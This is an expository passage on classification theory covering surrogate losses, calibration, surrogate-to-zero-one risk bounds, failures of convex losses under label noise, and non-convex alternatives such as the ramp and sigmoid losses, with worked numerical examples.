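Practitioners usually replace the zero-one loss with a surrogate loss, a function of the margin $m$ that gradient methods can minimise. The best-known convex surrogates are the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$. AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a weighted vote, uses the exponential loss.

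The logistic loss is the two-class case of cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural networks. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label. If a model turns a score $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for the label +1, it assigns the true label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

### What convexity restores

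In a linear model, example $i$ has the margin $y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle$, which is linear in $w$. A convex function of a linear function is convex, and so is an average of convex functions. The surrogate risk is therefore convex in $w$, and any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum.

With surrogate loss $\phi$, example $i$ contributes $\phi'(m_i)\,y_ix_i$ to the gradient. A convex decreasing loss is at least as steep at a negative margin as at zero, so misclassified examples always affect the gradient. With the logistic loss, each one contributes a vector at least half as long as $x_i$, however far it is on the wrong side of the boundary.

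Suppose all inputs have length at most 1. The slope of the hinge loss is −1 or 0, so the risk is Lipschitz with constant 1, and the $1/\sqrt{T}$ bound for the subgradient method applies. The theorems for smooth functions don't apply, because the hinge loss has a kink at $m = 1$. The logistic loss satisfies both sets of assumptions, because its slope lies between −1 and 0 and its second derivative is at most 1/4. The exponential loss is convex, but it gets steeper without limit as the margin falls, so the risk is Lipschitz only if the weights stay in a bounded region. For weight vectors of length up to 10, the constant is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

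A Lipschitz surrogate also removes the bias that the zero-one loss causes in stochastic gradients.

All these guarantees are about the surrogate risk, and a separate argument has to connect its minimiser to the number of mistakes.

### Why an upper bound is not enough

The hinge loss, the exponential loss, and the logistic loss divided by $\ln 2$ are never below the zero-one loss, so a classifier's error rate is at most its surrogate risk. This bound is informative if the surrogate risk is close to zero, but noisy labels can make that impossible. For an input whose label is + with probability 0.7, the average hinge loss is at least 0.6 whatever the score. The bound on the error rate is then at least 60%, while always predicting + gives an error rate of 30%.

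A convex upper bound can even have a minimiser that doesn't favour either label. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, give the example

$$\phi(m) = e^{-2m} \text{ if } m \le 0, \qquad \phi(m) = e^{-m} \text{ if } m > 0.$$

This function is convex and decreasing, and it is at least 1 wherever the prediction is wrong. Suppose an input has label + with probability 0.6. If its score is $s$, the average loss is $0.6\,\phi(s) + 0.4\,\phi(-s)$. Just to the right of $s = 0$ the slope of this average is $0.6(-1) + 0.4(2) = 0.2$, and just to the left it is $0.6(-2) + 0.4(1) = -0.8$. The average loss is therefore lowest at $s = 0$, a score that does not indicate that + is more likely. The minimum is also at $s = 0$ for every other probability of + between 1/3 and 2/3.

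### Calibration

The property that a surrogate needs is calibration, which Bartlett and colleagues define one input at a time. Let $p$ be the probability that the input's label is +, and let

$$C_p(s) = p\,\phi(s) + (1-p)\,\phi(-s)$$

be the average loss at score $s$. Write $H(p)$ for its lowest value over all scores, and $H^-(p)$ for its lowest value over scores that are zero or have the sign of the less likely label. The loss is calibrated if $H^-(p) > H(p)$ for every $p$ other than 1/2. In other words, a score with the wrong sign can never come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.

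Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex surrogate is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at $m = 0$ and its slope there is negative.

The test's sufficiency follows from the slope of $C_p$ at $s = 0$, which is $(2p-1)\,\phi'(0)$. If $p > 1/2$ and $\phi'(0) < 0$, this slope is negative, so some positive score has a lower average loss than a score of zero. Because $C_p$ is convex, every negative score has a higher average loss than a score of zero. Hence $H^-(p) = \phi(0)$, which is greater than $H(p)$. The same argument with the signs reversed covers $p < 1/2$. If the loss instead has a kink at zero, its one-sided slopes there differ, so zero is the best score for a range of probabilities around 1/2, as in the example above.

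The hinge, logistic and exponential losses have slopes −1, −1/2 and −1 at zero, so all three are calibrated. The kink in the hinge loss doesn't affect this because it is at $m = 1$. The Perceptron's loss, $\max(0, -m)$, has its kink at zero and is not calibrated. Its average is lowest at $s = 0$ for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

### From surrogate risk to error rate

Let $s(x)$ be the score that a classifier assigns to input $x$, and let $F(s)$ and $F_\phi(s)$ be its population zero-one risk and surrogate risk. Let $F^*$ and $F_\phi^*$ be the lowest values of these risks over all functions, not only those in some chosen class. For a convex calibrated loss, Bartlett and colleagues prove that

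$$\psi\big(F(s) - F^*\big) \le F_\phi(s) - F_\phi^*, \qquad \text{where } \psi(t) = \phi(0) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+t}{2}\right).$$

The function $\psi$ depends only on the loss. It satisfies $\psi(0) = 0$ and $\psi(t) > 0$ for every $t > 0$, so if the excess surrogate risk goes to zero, the excess error does too.

The proof has three steps:

1. At an input with probability $p(x)$, predicting the less likely label raises the chance of error by $|2p(x) - 1|$. The excess error $F(s) - F^*$ is the average of this quantity, counted as zero where the classifier predicts the likelier label.
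2. $H$ is the lowest of a family of straight lines in $p$, so it is concave and $\psi$ is convex. By Jensen's inequality, $\psi$ of an average is at most the average of $\psi$. So $\psi(F(s) - F^*)$ is at most the average of $\psi(|2p(x)-1|)$ over the same inputs, again counting zero elsewhere.
3. By definition, $\psi(|2p-1|)$ equals $H^-(p) - H(p)$, the smallest excess loss that a score with the wrong sign can have. The classifier's excess loss is at least this much where its prediction is the less likely label, and at least zero elsewhere. Averaging over all inputs gives $F_\phi(s) - F_\phi^*$.

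Improving this inequality requires assumptions about the data. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, some distribution and classifier have excess error exactly $t$ and excess surrogate risk arbitrarily close to $\psi(t)$.

### An input with 70% positive labels

For the earlier input whose label is + with probability 0.7, the average logistic loss at score $s$ is $0.7\ln(1+e^{-s}) + 0.3\ln(1+e^{s})$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^s = 7/3$, so the best score is $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. The average loss there is 0.611, compared with $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ at score zero. Since $2p - 1 = 0.4$, the difference of 0.082 is $\psi(0.4)$.

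| Loss | Best score at $p = 0.7$ | $\psi(t)$ | $\psi(0.4)$ | Excess error possible when excess surrogate risk is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | $t$ | 0.4 | 1 point |
| Exponential | 0.42 | $1 - \sqrt{1-t^2}$ | 0.083 | 14 points |
| Logistic | 0.85 | $\frac{1}{2}[(1+t)\ln(1+t) + (1-t)\ln(1-t)]$ | 0.082 | 14 points |

Predicting − at this input raises the chance of error by 0.4 and the average logistic loss by at least 0.082. If every input had $p = 0.7$, a classifier with an excess logistic risk of 0.0082 could predict the less likely label on at most a tenth of the inputs, so its excess error would be at most 4 percentage points.

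The 14 points in the last column come from inputs whose labels are closer to 50/50. If every label is + with probability 0.57, a classifier that gives every input a tiny negative score has an excess error of 14 points, but an excess logistic risk of only about 0.01.

The guarantee improves if $p(x)$ is never close to one half. Under Massart noise with flip probabilities of at most 30%, every $|2p(x)-1|$ is at least 0.4. Since $\psi$ is convex and starts at zero, $\psi(t)/t$ never falls as $t$ grows, so each input where the classifier disagrees with the best one adds at least $0.082/0.4$ times as much to the excess logistic risk as it adds to the excess error. The excess error is therefore at most about 4.9 times the excess logistic risk, and an excess logistic risk of 0.01 now guarantees an excess error of at most about 4.9 percentage points instead of 14. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*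 (Zhong, 2025) proves linear bounds of this kind for the logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses. Bartlett and colleagues treat the more general case in which probabilities near one half are rare but can occur.

Comparing figures for different losses can mislead, because multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies $\psi$ by the same constant. For example, Zhong uses base-2 logarithms, which changes 0.082 to 0.119. The shape of $\psi$ near zero is more informative, because rescaling cannot turn a curve into a straight line.

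The hinge loss has the better shape, but its scores give less information about the label's probability. If the best logistic score is 0.85, the label is + with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.85}) \approx 0.7$. The best hinge score is 1 whether that probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

### Smooth losses and the square-root rate

The logistic and exponential transforms both behave like $t^2/2$ for small $t$, so the upper bound on excess error shrinks like the square root of the excess surrogate risk. Reducing this bound by a factor of 10 requires reducing the excess surrogate risk by a factor of 100.

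Smoothness makes this hard to avoid. With $t = 2p - 1$, the average loss near score zero is approximately

$$C_p(s) \approx \phi(0) + t\,\phi'(0)\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi''(0)\,s^2.$$

The lowest point of this parabola is $t^2\phi'(0)^2/(2\phi''(0))$ below $\phi(0)$. When the labels are nearly balanced, both the best score and the downward slope at zero are proportional to $t$, so the most the average loss can fall from its value at zero is proportional to $t^2$. With the hinge loss, the average loss is a straight line between scores −1 and 1, so the best score is 1 as soon as $p$ exceeds one half, and the average loss falls by $t$.

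Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) show in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* that the square-root rate holds, in both directions, for every convex loss with a continuous second derivative, a negative slope at zero and positive curvature at zero. They also prove it for cross-entropy with more than two classes. Earlier work had led many researchers to think that a convex loss could be smooth or have a linear guarantee, but not both.

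The assumption of positive curvature at zero turns out to be essential. Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, construct losses that are convex and smooth and still have a linear guarantee. With two classes, their variant of cross-entropy works out to

$$\phi(m) = \begin{cases} 1 + \ln(1+e^{-1-m}) & \text{if } m \le -1,\\ \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{m}{2} & \text{if } -1 < m < 1,\\ \ln(1+e^{1-m}) & \text{if } m \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

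This is the logistic loss split at margin zero, with a straight piece of slope −1/2 inserted between the halves. The slopes match at both joins, so the function is still smooth, but it has no curvature at zero.

For the input with $p = 0.7$, the best score is now 1.85, which is the logistic score plus 1. The lowest average loss is 0.911, compared with 1.193 at score zero, so $\psi(0.4)$ is about 0.282. In general, $\psi(t)$ equals $t/2$ plus the logistic transform. An excess surrogate risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees an excess error of at most about 2 percentage points, which is close to the hinge loss's guarantee and much better than the logistic loss's 14 points. Subtracting 1 from the best score gives $\ln(7/3)$, which still determines the probability.

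The general construction starts from $H$, which for the logistic loss is the entropy of the label, $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Cao and colleagues add the lowest possible zero-one risk, $\min(p, 1-p)$, and then use convex duality to find the loss whose $H$ is this sum. The corner of the added term at $p = 1/2$ becomes the straight piece in the loss. The same construction works for any problem with finitely many possible predictions.

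A smooth loss with a linear guarantee cannot be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature cannot stay above a positive constant, and many optimisation methods converge faster on strongly convex losses. The multiplier in the basic theorem also equals the number of possible predictions, so with 1,000 classes an excess surrogate risk of 0.0001 guarantees only an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Drawing the predicted class at random, with probabilities that the method computes from the scores, reduces the multiplier to 1.

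### When the learner cannot choose every function

So far $F_\phi^*$ has been the lowest surrogate risk over all functions, so the learner could choose the score at each input separately. A linear model does not allow this, because changing $w$ to adjust the score at one input also changes the scores at others.

If the five points in the example are the whole population, each equally likely, then minimising the average logistic loss over scores of the form $wx + b$ gives $w \approx 1.09$ and a threshold of about 2.43. The resulting classifier gets the inputs 2 and 3 wrong, so its risk is 0.4, twice the lowest possible risk of 0.2. The logistic loss is calibrated and the minimisation is exact, but calibration does not guarantee that minimising the loss finds the best classifier in a restricted class.

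Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced consistency bounds for restricted classes in 2022, and Zhong's thesis develops them further. Let opt and $\text{opt}_\phi$ be the lowest zero-one and surrogate risks in the class. If the class can produce any score at any single input, the bound is

$$\psi\big(F(s) - \text{opt} + M\big) \le F_\phi(s) - \text{opt}_\phi + M_\phi.$$

The new terms $M$ and $M_\phi$ are called minimisability gaps. $M_\phi$ is $\text{opt}_\phi$ minus the lowest average loss that the class can achieve at each input on its own, averaged over the inputs. $M$ is the same quantity for the zero-one loss. A gap is never negative, and it measures how much higher the lowest achievable loss is when one set of parameters must be used for all inputs.

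In the five-point example, for any single input, some linear score fits it arbitrarily well, so the lowest loss at each input is 0. The gaps are therefore the lowest average losses over all five inputs, which are 0.484 for the logistic loss and 0.2 for the zero-one loss. For the logistic minimiser, the bound becomes $\psi(F(s)) \le 0.484$, which means an error rate of at most 89%. The true error rate is 40%, so the bound is correct but nearly useless.

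Mao and colleagues point out that minimising the surrogate perfectly within a class does not in general guarantee the lowest zero-one risk in that class. More data or longer training would not close the gap, because it depends only on the loss, the class and the distribution.

If the weights are unlimited, as in this example, the new bound is the same as the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues. The class can reach every score at any given input, so subtracting $\text{opt}_\phi$ and adding $M_\phi$ is the same as subtracting $F_\phi^*$. The bounds differ when the class limits the scores, which changes both the gaps and $\psi$. For the hinge loss and linear scores $\langle w, x\rangle + b$ with $|b| \le B$, Zhong finds that $\psi(t) = \min(B, 1)\,t$. An input at the origin has score $b$, whatever $w$ is, so with $B = 0.5$ it cannot reach the ideal hinge score of 1. The guarantee is then half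 as strong, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 allows 2 percentage points of excess error, before accounting for the gaps.

The gaps are zero if the class contains all functions or if some classifier in it has zero risk. Mao and colleagues consider the second condition especially relevant to large neural networks.

### When the training loss is nearly zero

A large network can often fit its training examples almost perfectly, and then a much simpler argument applies. A misclassified example has a margin of at most zero, so its logistic loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Losses are never negative, so $k$ mistakes among $n$ examples make the average loss at least $k\ln 2/n$. Therefore, if the average logistic loss is below

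$$\frac{\ln 2}{n},$$

the classifier makes no training mistakes. With 10,000 examples, this threshold is about 0.00007. Above the threshold, the same inequality still limits the error rate to the average loss divided by $\ln 2$, so an average loss of 0.01 allows at most 1.4% mistakes.

The threshold is the same for cross-entropy with any number of classes. If the model assigns the true class a probability above one half, no other class can have a higher probability. So when the model makes a mistake, the true class has probability at most one half and the loss is at least $\ln 2$. The hinge and exponential losses are at least 1 on every mistake, so their threshold is $1/n$.

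The converse is false. If every margin is 0.01, there are no mistakes, but the average logistic loss is 0.688.

For linear models on separable data, the argument guarantees that gradient descent can reach zero training mistakes. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and some weight vector of length 1 gives every example a margin of at least 0.1. Multiplying that vector by 115 raises the margins to at least 11.5 and lowers the average logistic loss to about 0.00001 or less. On a convex function with smoothness constant $L$, gradient descent from $w = 0$ with step size $1/L$ comes within $L\|v\|^2/(2T)$ of the value at any point $v$ after $T$ steps. With $L = 1/4$ and $n = 10{,}000$, about 28 million steps are enough to bring the loss below $(\ln 2)/n$. The Perceptron needs at most 100 updates on the same data, so this calculation is useful mainly as proof that gradient descent on a surrogate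 can minimise the zero-one risk when the minimum is zero.

In a neural network, the logistic loss is still convex in the score, but the score is not linear in the weights. The loss is therefore not convex in the weights, and the theorem about gradient descent no longer applies. The $(\ln 2)/n$ argument still holds, because it uses only the values of the losses, and it helps explain the success of cross-entropy training. If optimisation brings the loss close enough to zero, the choice between the surrogate and the zero-one loss no longer matters on the training set, because the same network minimises both. The argument does not explain why gradient descent so often reaches such a low loss when the loss is not convex.

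The argument also doesn't cover new data. The classifier from the first section that stores its training examples could give each stored label a margin of 20, for an average logistic loss of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ on those examples, and still be wrong on half of all new inputs.

With noisy labels, fitting the training set moves a network away from the minimiser of the population risk. At an input where the label is + with probability 0.7, the population logistic risk is lowest at a score of 0.85. But a training set usually contains each input only once. If the label in the training set happens to be −, the training loss at that input keeps falling as the score goes to minus infinity. When 30% of the labels are flipped at random, a network with no training mistakes predicts the less likely label on about 30% of its training inputs. Calibration cannot explain why a network this far from the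 minimiser would predict well on other inputs.

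## When convex surrogates fail, and bounded non-convex alternatives

In the five-point example, let the score be $x - t$ and replace the zero-one loss with the hinge loss. For any threshold $t$ from 2 to 3, only the inputs 2 and 3 have a nonzero loss, and their losses add up to $(t-1) + (4-t) = 3$. The average hinge loss is therefore 0.6 on this interval and higher everywhere else. The zero-one risk is 0.2 at $t = 3$ but 0.4 on the rest of the interval, so minimising the hinge loss does not favour 3 over a worse threshold such as 2.5.

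The threshold 1.5 makes only one mistake, but its average hinge loss is higher:

| Input and label | Hinge loss at $t = 1.5$ | Hinge loss at $t = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, − | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, + | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3, − | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4, + | 0 | 0 |
| 5, + | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3 |

The hinge loss of a mistake grows with its distance from the boundary. At $t = 1.5$ the input 3 is 1.5 units on the wrong side and has a loss of 2.5, and two correct predictions close to the boundary add another 1, for a total of 3.5. Two mistakes at a distance of 0.5 have a total loss of 3. Letting the slope of the score vary as well does not help, because the lowest average loss, about 0.53, is then at slope 2/3 and threshold 2.5, where the zero-one risk is still 0.4. The hinge loss is calibrated, but calibration guarantees success only for a learner that can choose any function.

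### How bad the minimiser can be

The loss of a factor of two in this example is mild. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues put four groups of examples on a line in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012). A fraction $\nu/2$ lies at −1 with label +, and the same fraction lies at +1 with label −. The rest are split equally between $M$ with label + and $-M$ with label −, where $M$ is small. Predicting the sign of $x$ is wrong only on the fraction $\nu$.

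By symmetry, the best threshold for a convex loss $\phi$ is zero, so the score is $wx$ and the average loss is

$$(1-\nu)\,\phi(wM) + \nu\,\phi(-w).$$

Its slope at $w = 0$ is $\phi'(0)\,[(1-\nu)M - \nu]$. Any calibrated convex loss has $\phi'(0) < 0$, so this slope is positive when $M$ is less than $\nu/(1-\nu)$. The minimum is then at a negative $w$, so the classifier predicts the opposite of the sign of $x$. With $\nu = 1\%$ and $M = 0.01$, the classifier is wrong on 99% of the examples.

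The trouble comes from the 99% of examples that lie so close to the boundary that they barely affect the loss. Ben-David and colleagues therefore also study data with a margin. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and some weight vector of length at most $B$ gives all but a fraction $\nu$ of the examples a margin of at least 1. The hinge loss is zero on the good examples and at most $B+1$ on the others, so the average is at most $(B+1)\nu$. The minimiser's average is no higher, and the hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss. The minimiser's error rate is therefore at most

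$$(B+1)\,\nu.$$

No convex loss can guarantee an error below half the hinge loss's bound, unless half that bound exceeds 50%. With $B = 10$ and $\nu = 1\%$, the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 11%, so no convex loss can guarantee less than 5.5%.

The proof of the lower bound again uses groups of examples on a line. Suppose 1% of the examples lie at −1 with the label +, 5% at −0.1 with the label −, and 94% at 0.1 with the label +. A threshold at zero misclassifies 1% of the examples, but its average hinge loss is at least 0.11 because the examples at −1 are far on the wrong side. Giving every input the score 1 results in an average hinge loss of only 0.10, so the hinge loss minimiser predicts + everywhere and misclassifies 5%.

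When $B$ is large, the squared hinge and exponential losses do worse than the hinge loss. The worst-case error grows with $B^2$ for the squared hinge loss and exponentially in $B$ for the exponential loss. The logistic loss behaves similarly to the hinge loss.

### Wrong labels far from the origin

These data sets are artificial, so one might hope that natural inputs such as Gaussian ones avoid the problem. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, prove that they do not. They construct a single distribution with Gaussian inputs on which every convex, decreasing loss has a minimiser whose error is at least of order

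$$\text{opt}\cdot\sqrt{\ln(1/\text{opt})}.$$

The noise consists of wrong labels far from the origin, and it doesn't depend on the loss.

Here is a simplified version in the plane. Inside a circle of radius $Z$, a weight vector $w^*$ determines the labels. Outside it, another weight vector $u$, at a right angle to $w^*$, determines them, so $w^*$ is wrong on half of the outer inputs. With $Z \approx 3.03$, 1% of Gaussian inputs are outside the circle, and $w^*$ has an error rate of 0.5%. Now minimise the simplest convex loss, $\phi(m) = -m$, over weight vectors of length 1. The minimiser points along the average of $yx$, in which each input counts in proportion to its length. The outer inputs are long, so they tilt the minimiser by about 1.6 degrees towards $u$. The minimiser therefore mislabels about 0.9% of the inner inputs, and its total error rate is about 1.35%.

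In general the outer inputs pull with a force of about opt times $Z$, and $Z$ is of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\text{opt})}$ for a Gaussian. A curved convex loss does not reduce this pull, because it is at least as steep at a large negative margin as at a small one. Heavier tails put the same fraction of inputs further out, so the damage is greater:

| Distribution of inputs | Error of any convex loss, at least of order | Value for opt = 0.1%, ignoring constants |
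|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\text{opt}\sqrt{\ln(1/\text{opt})}$ | 0.26% |
| Log-concave (such as exponential tails) | $\text{opt}\ln(1/\text{opt})$ | 0.69% |
| Heavy tails, density falling like $\lVert x\rVert^{-(2+s)}$ in the plane | $\text{opt}^{1-1/s}$ | 1% for $s = 3$ |

### Logistic regression and a second convex step

For logistic regression, the error can be worse than the table suggests. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) constructs bounded inputs for which the minimiser's error is at least $\sqrt{\text{opt}}/(60\pi)$. This matches, up to constants, an upper bound of order $\sqrt{\text{opt}}$ that Frei and co-authors proved in 2021. The constant is small, so the lower bound exceeds opt itself only when opt is below about 0.003%. When opt is one in 100 million, the minimiser makes at least 53 times as many mistakes as necessary.

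Most of the inputs in the construction are uniform on a disc, and the correct label is the sign of the first coordinate. Two small squares at a distance of 1 from the origin, with total probability opt, have wrong labels. They make long weight vectors expensive, so near the correct direction the minimiser's length is at most $10/\sqrt{\text{opt}}$. Two thin strips of width $\sqrt{\text{opt}}$ lie along the true boundary, one on the right above the horizontal axis and one on the left below it. Their labels are correct, but their margins are at most about 10, so the logistic loss still has some slope there. Both strips pull the weight vector upwards, and the pull is not cancelled by anything else until the vector has turned by an angle of order $\sqrt{\text{opt}}$. (A fourth part of the distribution only balances the variances.)

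The strips matter because the density of the inputs jumps at their edges. Ji and colleagues show that if the density instead changes gradually with direction, the minimiser's error is of order $\text{opt}$ for bounded inputs and of order $\text{opt}\ln(1/\text{opt})$ for Gaussian inputs.

For other inputs, they repair logistic regression with one more convex step:

1. Run logistic regression and rescale the result to a vector $v$ of length 1. Its angle to the best weight vector is at most of order $\sqrt{\text{opt}+\varepsilon}$ for bounded inputs.
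2. Starting from $v$, run stochastic gradient descent on the loss $\max(0, -m)$, allowing only weight vectors with $\langle w, v\rangle \ge 1$.

Ji and colleagues call the second loss the hinge loss, but it is the Perceptron's loss. On its own it would be useless, because $w = 0$ minimises it. The constraint rules out that solution, and the first step ensures that the allowed region contains good weight vectors. Correctly labelled examples have zero loss, so the strips no longer pull on $w$. If $w$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the best direction, its excess loss is at least

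$$c\,\|w\|\,\theta^2 - R\,\|w\|\,\theta\cdot\text{opt},$$

where $R$ is the length of the longest input and $c$ depends on the distribution. A weight vector with almost the lowest loss must therefore have an angle of order opt.

With about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, the best iterate of the second step has an expected error of order $\text{opt} + \varepsilon$ for bounded inputs. For inputs with exponential tails, the opt term is multiplied by $\ln(1/\text{opt})$. It is an open problem whether a small fixed number of convex steps can remove that factor.

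A longer sequence of convex losses can approximate the zero-one loss more closely. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) starts from a loss that equals $(1-\lambda)\,|\langle w, x\rangle|$ on a mistake and $-\lambda\,|\langle w, x\rangle|$ on a correct prediction. Dividing this loss by $|\langle w, x\rangle|$ would give the zero-one loss minus $\lambda$, which is not convex, so the algorithm divides by a factor that depends on a separate vector $v$. The loss stays convex in $w$ because $v$ is fixed during each minimisation, and a careful choice of $v$ makes the loss behave like the zero-one loss.

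### Random label flips and boosting

Random label flips are much milder than the adversarial noise considered so far, since the best classifier on clean labels remains the best on noisy ones. Even so, *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) shows that random flips can make a convex loss fail. The theorem concerns boosting, whose weighted vote is a halfspace over the outputs of the weak classifiers. It covers every convex, decreasing loss that has a continuous derivative, a negative slope at zero and a limit of zero for large margins, including the exponential and logistic losses.

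Their data set has four examples in the plane, all with the label +:

- one at $(1, 0)$, which has a large margin;
- two at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$, which they call the penalizers;
- one at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$, which they call the puller.

The weight vector $(1, 0)$ labels all four examples correctly. If each label flips with probability $\eta$, then for every such loss and every $\eta$ between 0 and 1/2, some value of $\gamma$ makes the minimiser misclassify both penalizers, an error of 50% on the clean data.

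With the logistic loss, $\eta = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the minimiser is about $(2.3, 18.8)$. The first weight stays small because a larger one would give the flipped copies of the first example a very large loss. With a first weight of 2.3, the other three examples have scores close to zero, so the loss falls if the second weight grows. The puller's score rises by five units for every unit that each penalizer's score falls, so the second weight grows until the penalizers' scores are about −0.17. Stopping early doesn't prevent this, and even with a limit on the total size of the weights, the error can be arbitrarily close to 50% on a similar data set.

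Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, dispute the usual reading of this theorem, which blames convexity. They extend the negative result to losses that treat the two classes differently. They also show that the same kind of algorithm, with the same convex losses, finds the best predictor on these data at any noise level if it boosts decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers instead of halfspaces. A tree can give each of the three inputs its own score. With 10% of the labels flipped, the score that minimizes the logistic loss at each input is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which classifies all three correctly, but no linear score can equal 2.2 at all three.

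Long and Servedio had already noted that their proof depends on linear classifiers, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The reply shows that a richer class of classifiers removes this particular failure. It assumes that the training data cover every possible input, so it does not show how well the richer class would predict on new inputs.

### Losses that stop growing

The other way out keeps the halfspace and changes the loss. Suppose a loss satisfies $\phi(m) + \phi(-m) = 1$ for every margin. If labels flip with probability $\eta$, its average at a clean margin $m$ becomes

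$$(1-\eta)\,\phi(m) + \eta\,\phi(-m) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\phi(m).$$

The noisy risk is therefore a rescaled and shifted copy of the clean risk, so both have the same minimisers in any class of classifiers. A loss is called symmetric if its values at margins z and −z sum to the same constant for every z. The zero-one loss is symmetric except at margin zero.

A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line, because $\phi(m) = 1 - \phi(-m)$ makes it concave as well. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) studies one such loss, the "unhinged" loss $1 - m$. Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover this loss because the loss has no lower bound. With the length of $w$ fixed, the minimiser points along the average of $yx$. That direction labels Long and Servedio's four examples correctly, but it can misclassify other data even without noise. If the data are two copies of $(\gamma, -\gamma)$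 and one of $(\gamma, 6\gamma)$, all labelled +, the sum of $yx$ is $(3\gamma, 4\gamma)$, which gives the two copies negative scores, although $(1, 0)$ labels all three points correctly.

Bounded losses avoid both problems, at the cost of convexity. The two standard ones are

$$\text{ramp: } \min\!\big(1, \max(0, \tfrac{1-m}{2})\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid: } \frac{1}{1+e^{m/\sigma}}.$$

The ramp loss and the sigmoid loss are both symmetric. The ramp loss is half the difference of two hinge losses, one shifted by two units, so it is flat for margins below −1. The sigmoid loss falls from 1 to 0 more sharply as its width $\sigma$ shrinks, approaching the zero-one loss.

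In the five-point example with score $x - t$, the average ramp loss is 0.3 for every $t$ between 1 and 4, so it doesn't distinguish better thresholds from worse ones. Doubling the score to $2(x-t)$ makes the ramp twice as steep. The average is then 0.2 at $t = 1.5$ and $t = 3.5$ and 0.4 at $t = 2.5$, which equals the zero-one risk at those points. The steeper loss has two valleys. They are equally deep here, but when one is deeper, whether descent finds it could depend on the starting point.

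*A New Smooth Approximation to the Zero One Loss* (Hasan and Pal, 2015) reviews earlier methods for such losses. One method for the ramp loss replaces its concave part with a tangent line, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. An example whose margin is below −1 has no effect on the next round, so the method in effect ignores the worst outliers. Hasan and Pal's own loss is a logistic loss with a minimum probability added to the model's prediction. If that minimum is 1%, the loss on any example is at most about 4.6.

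They also reproduce training mistakes that Nguyen and Sanner reported on four small medical data sets:

| Data set | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Branch and bound | Smoothed zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 19 | 18 | 10 | 13 |
| Heart | 39 | 39 | 25 | 27 |
| Liver | 99 | 99 | 95 | 89 |
| Pima | 166 | 166 | 161 | 156 |
| Total | 323 | 322 | 291 | 285 |

The smoothed loss made 12% fewer mistakes than logistic regression. It also beat branch and bound on the last two data sets, so branch and bound cannot have finished its search on them.

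Boosting also has non-convex versions. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) introduces one and explains why noise harms AdaBoost more than its logistic counterpart. A mislabelled example with a large negative margin $m$ has a loss of $e^{-m}$ under AdaBoost, but only about $-m$ under the logistic version. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support the non-convex approach.

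### A guarantee for the sigmoid loss

A non-convex loss may have bad stationary points, so a theorem must rule them out. Diakonikolas and colleagues do this for the sigmoid loss with homogeneous halfspaces. They keep $w$ at length 1, so the margin is the distance from the boundary, with a minus sign for mistakes. They assume that the inputs, projected onto any plane, have a density that is bounded above, is at least some positive constant near the origin, and falls off fast enough. Gaussian, log-concave and many heavy-tailed distributions satisfy this.

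Let $w^*$ be a best halfspace, and let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be constants that depend only on the density bounds. Their structural lemma states that if $\text{opt} \le c_1\sigma$, then

$$\|\nabla L_\sigma(w)\| \ge c_2 \quad \text{whenever the angle between } w \text{ and } w^* \text{ lies between } c_3\sigma \text{ and } \pi - c_3\sigma,$$

where $L_\sigma$ is the population risk of the sigmoid loss. Any point with a small enough gradient is therefore within an angle $c_3\sigma$ of $w^*$ or of its opposite, $-w^*$. Under the assumption on the inputs, the fraction on which two halfspaces disagree is proportional to the angle between them, so one of $w$ and $-w$ has an error of at most opt plus a multiple of $\sigma$.

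The proof compares the gradient contributions of correctly and wrongly labelled inputs. The slope of the sigmoid loss is at most $e^{-|m|/\sigma}/\sigma$, so almost all of the gradient comes from inputs within a few multiples of $\sigma$ of the boundary. If the labels are correct, nearly all of these inputs push $w$ towards $w^*$. For Gaussian inputs, their total push approaches $1/\pi$ as $\sigma$ shrinks, which is the slope of the population zero-one risk $\theta/\pi$. Wrong labels push the other way, and their total push is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\text{opt}/\sigma}$.

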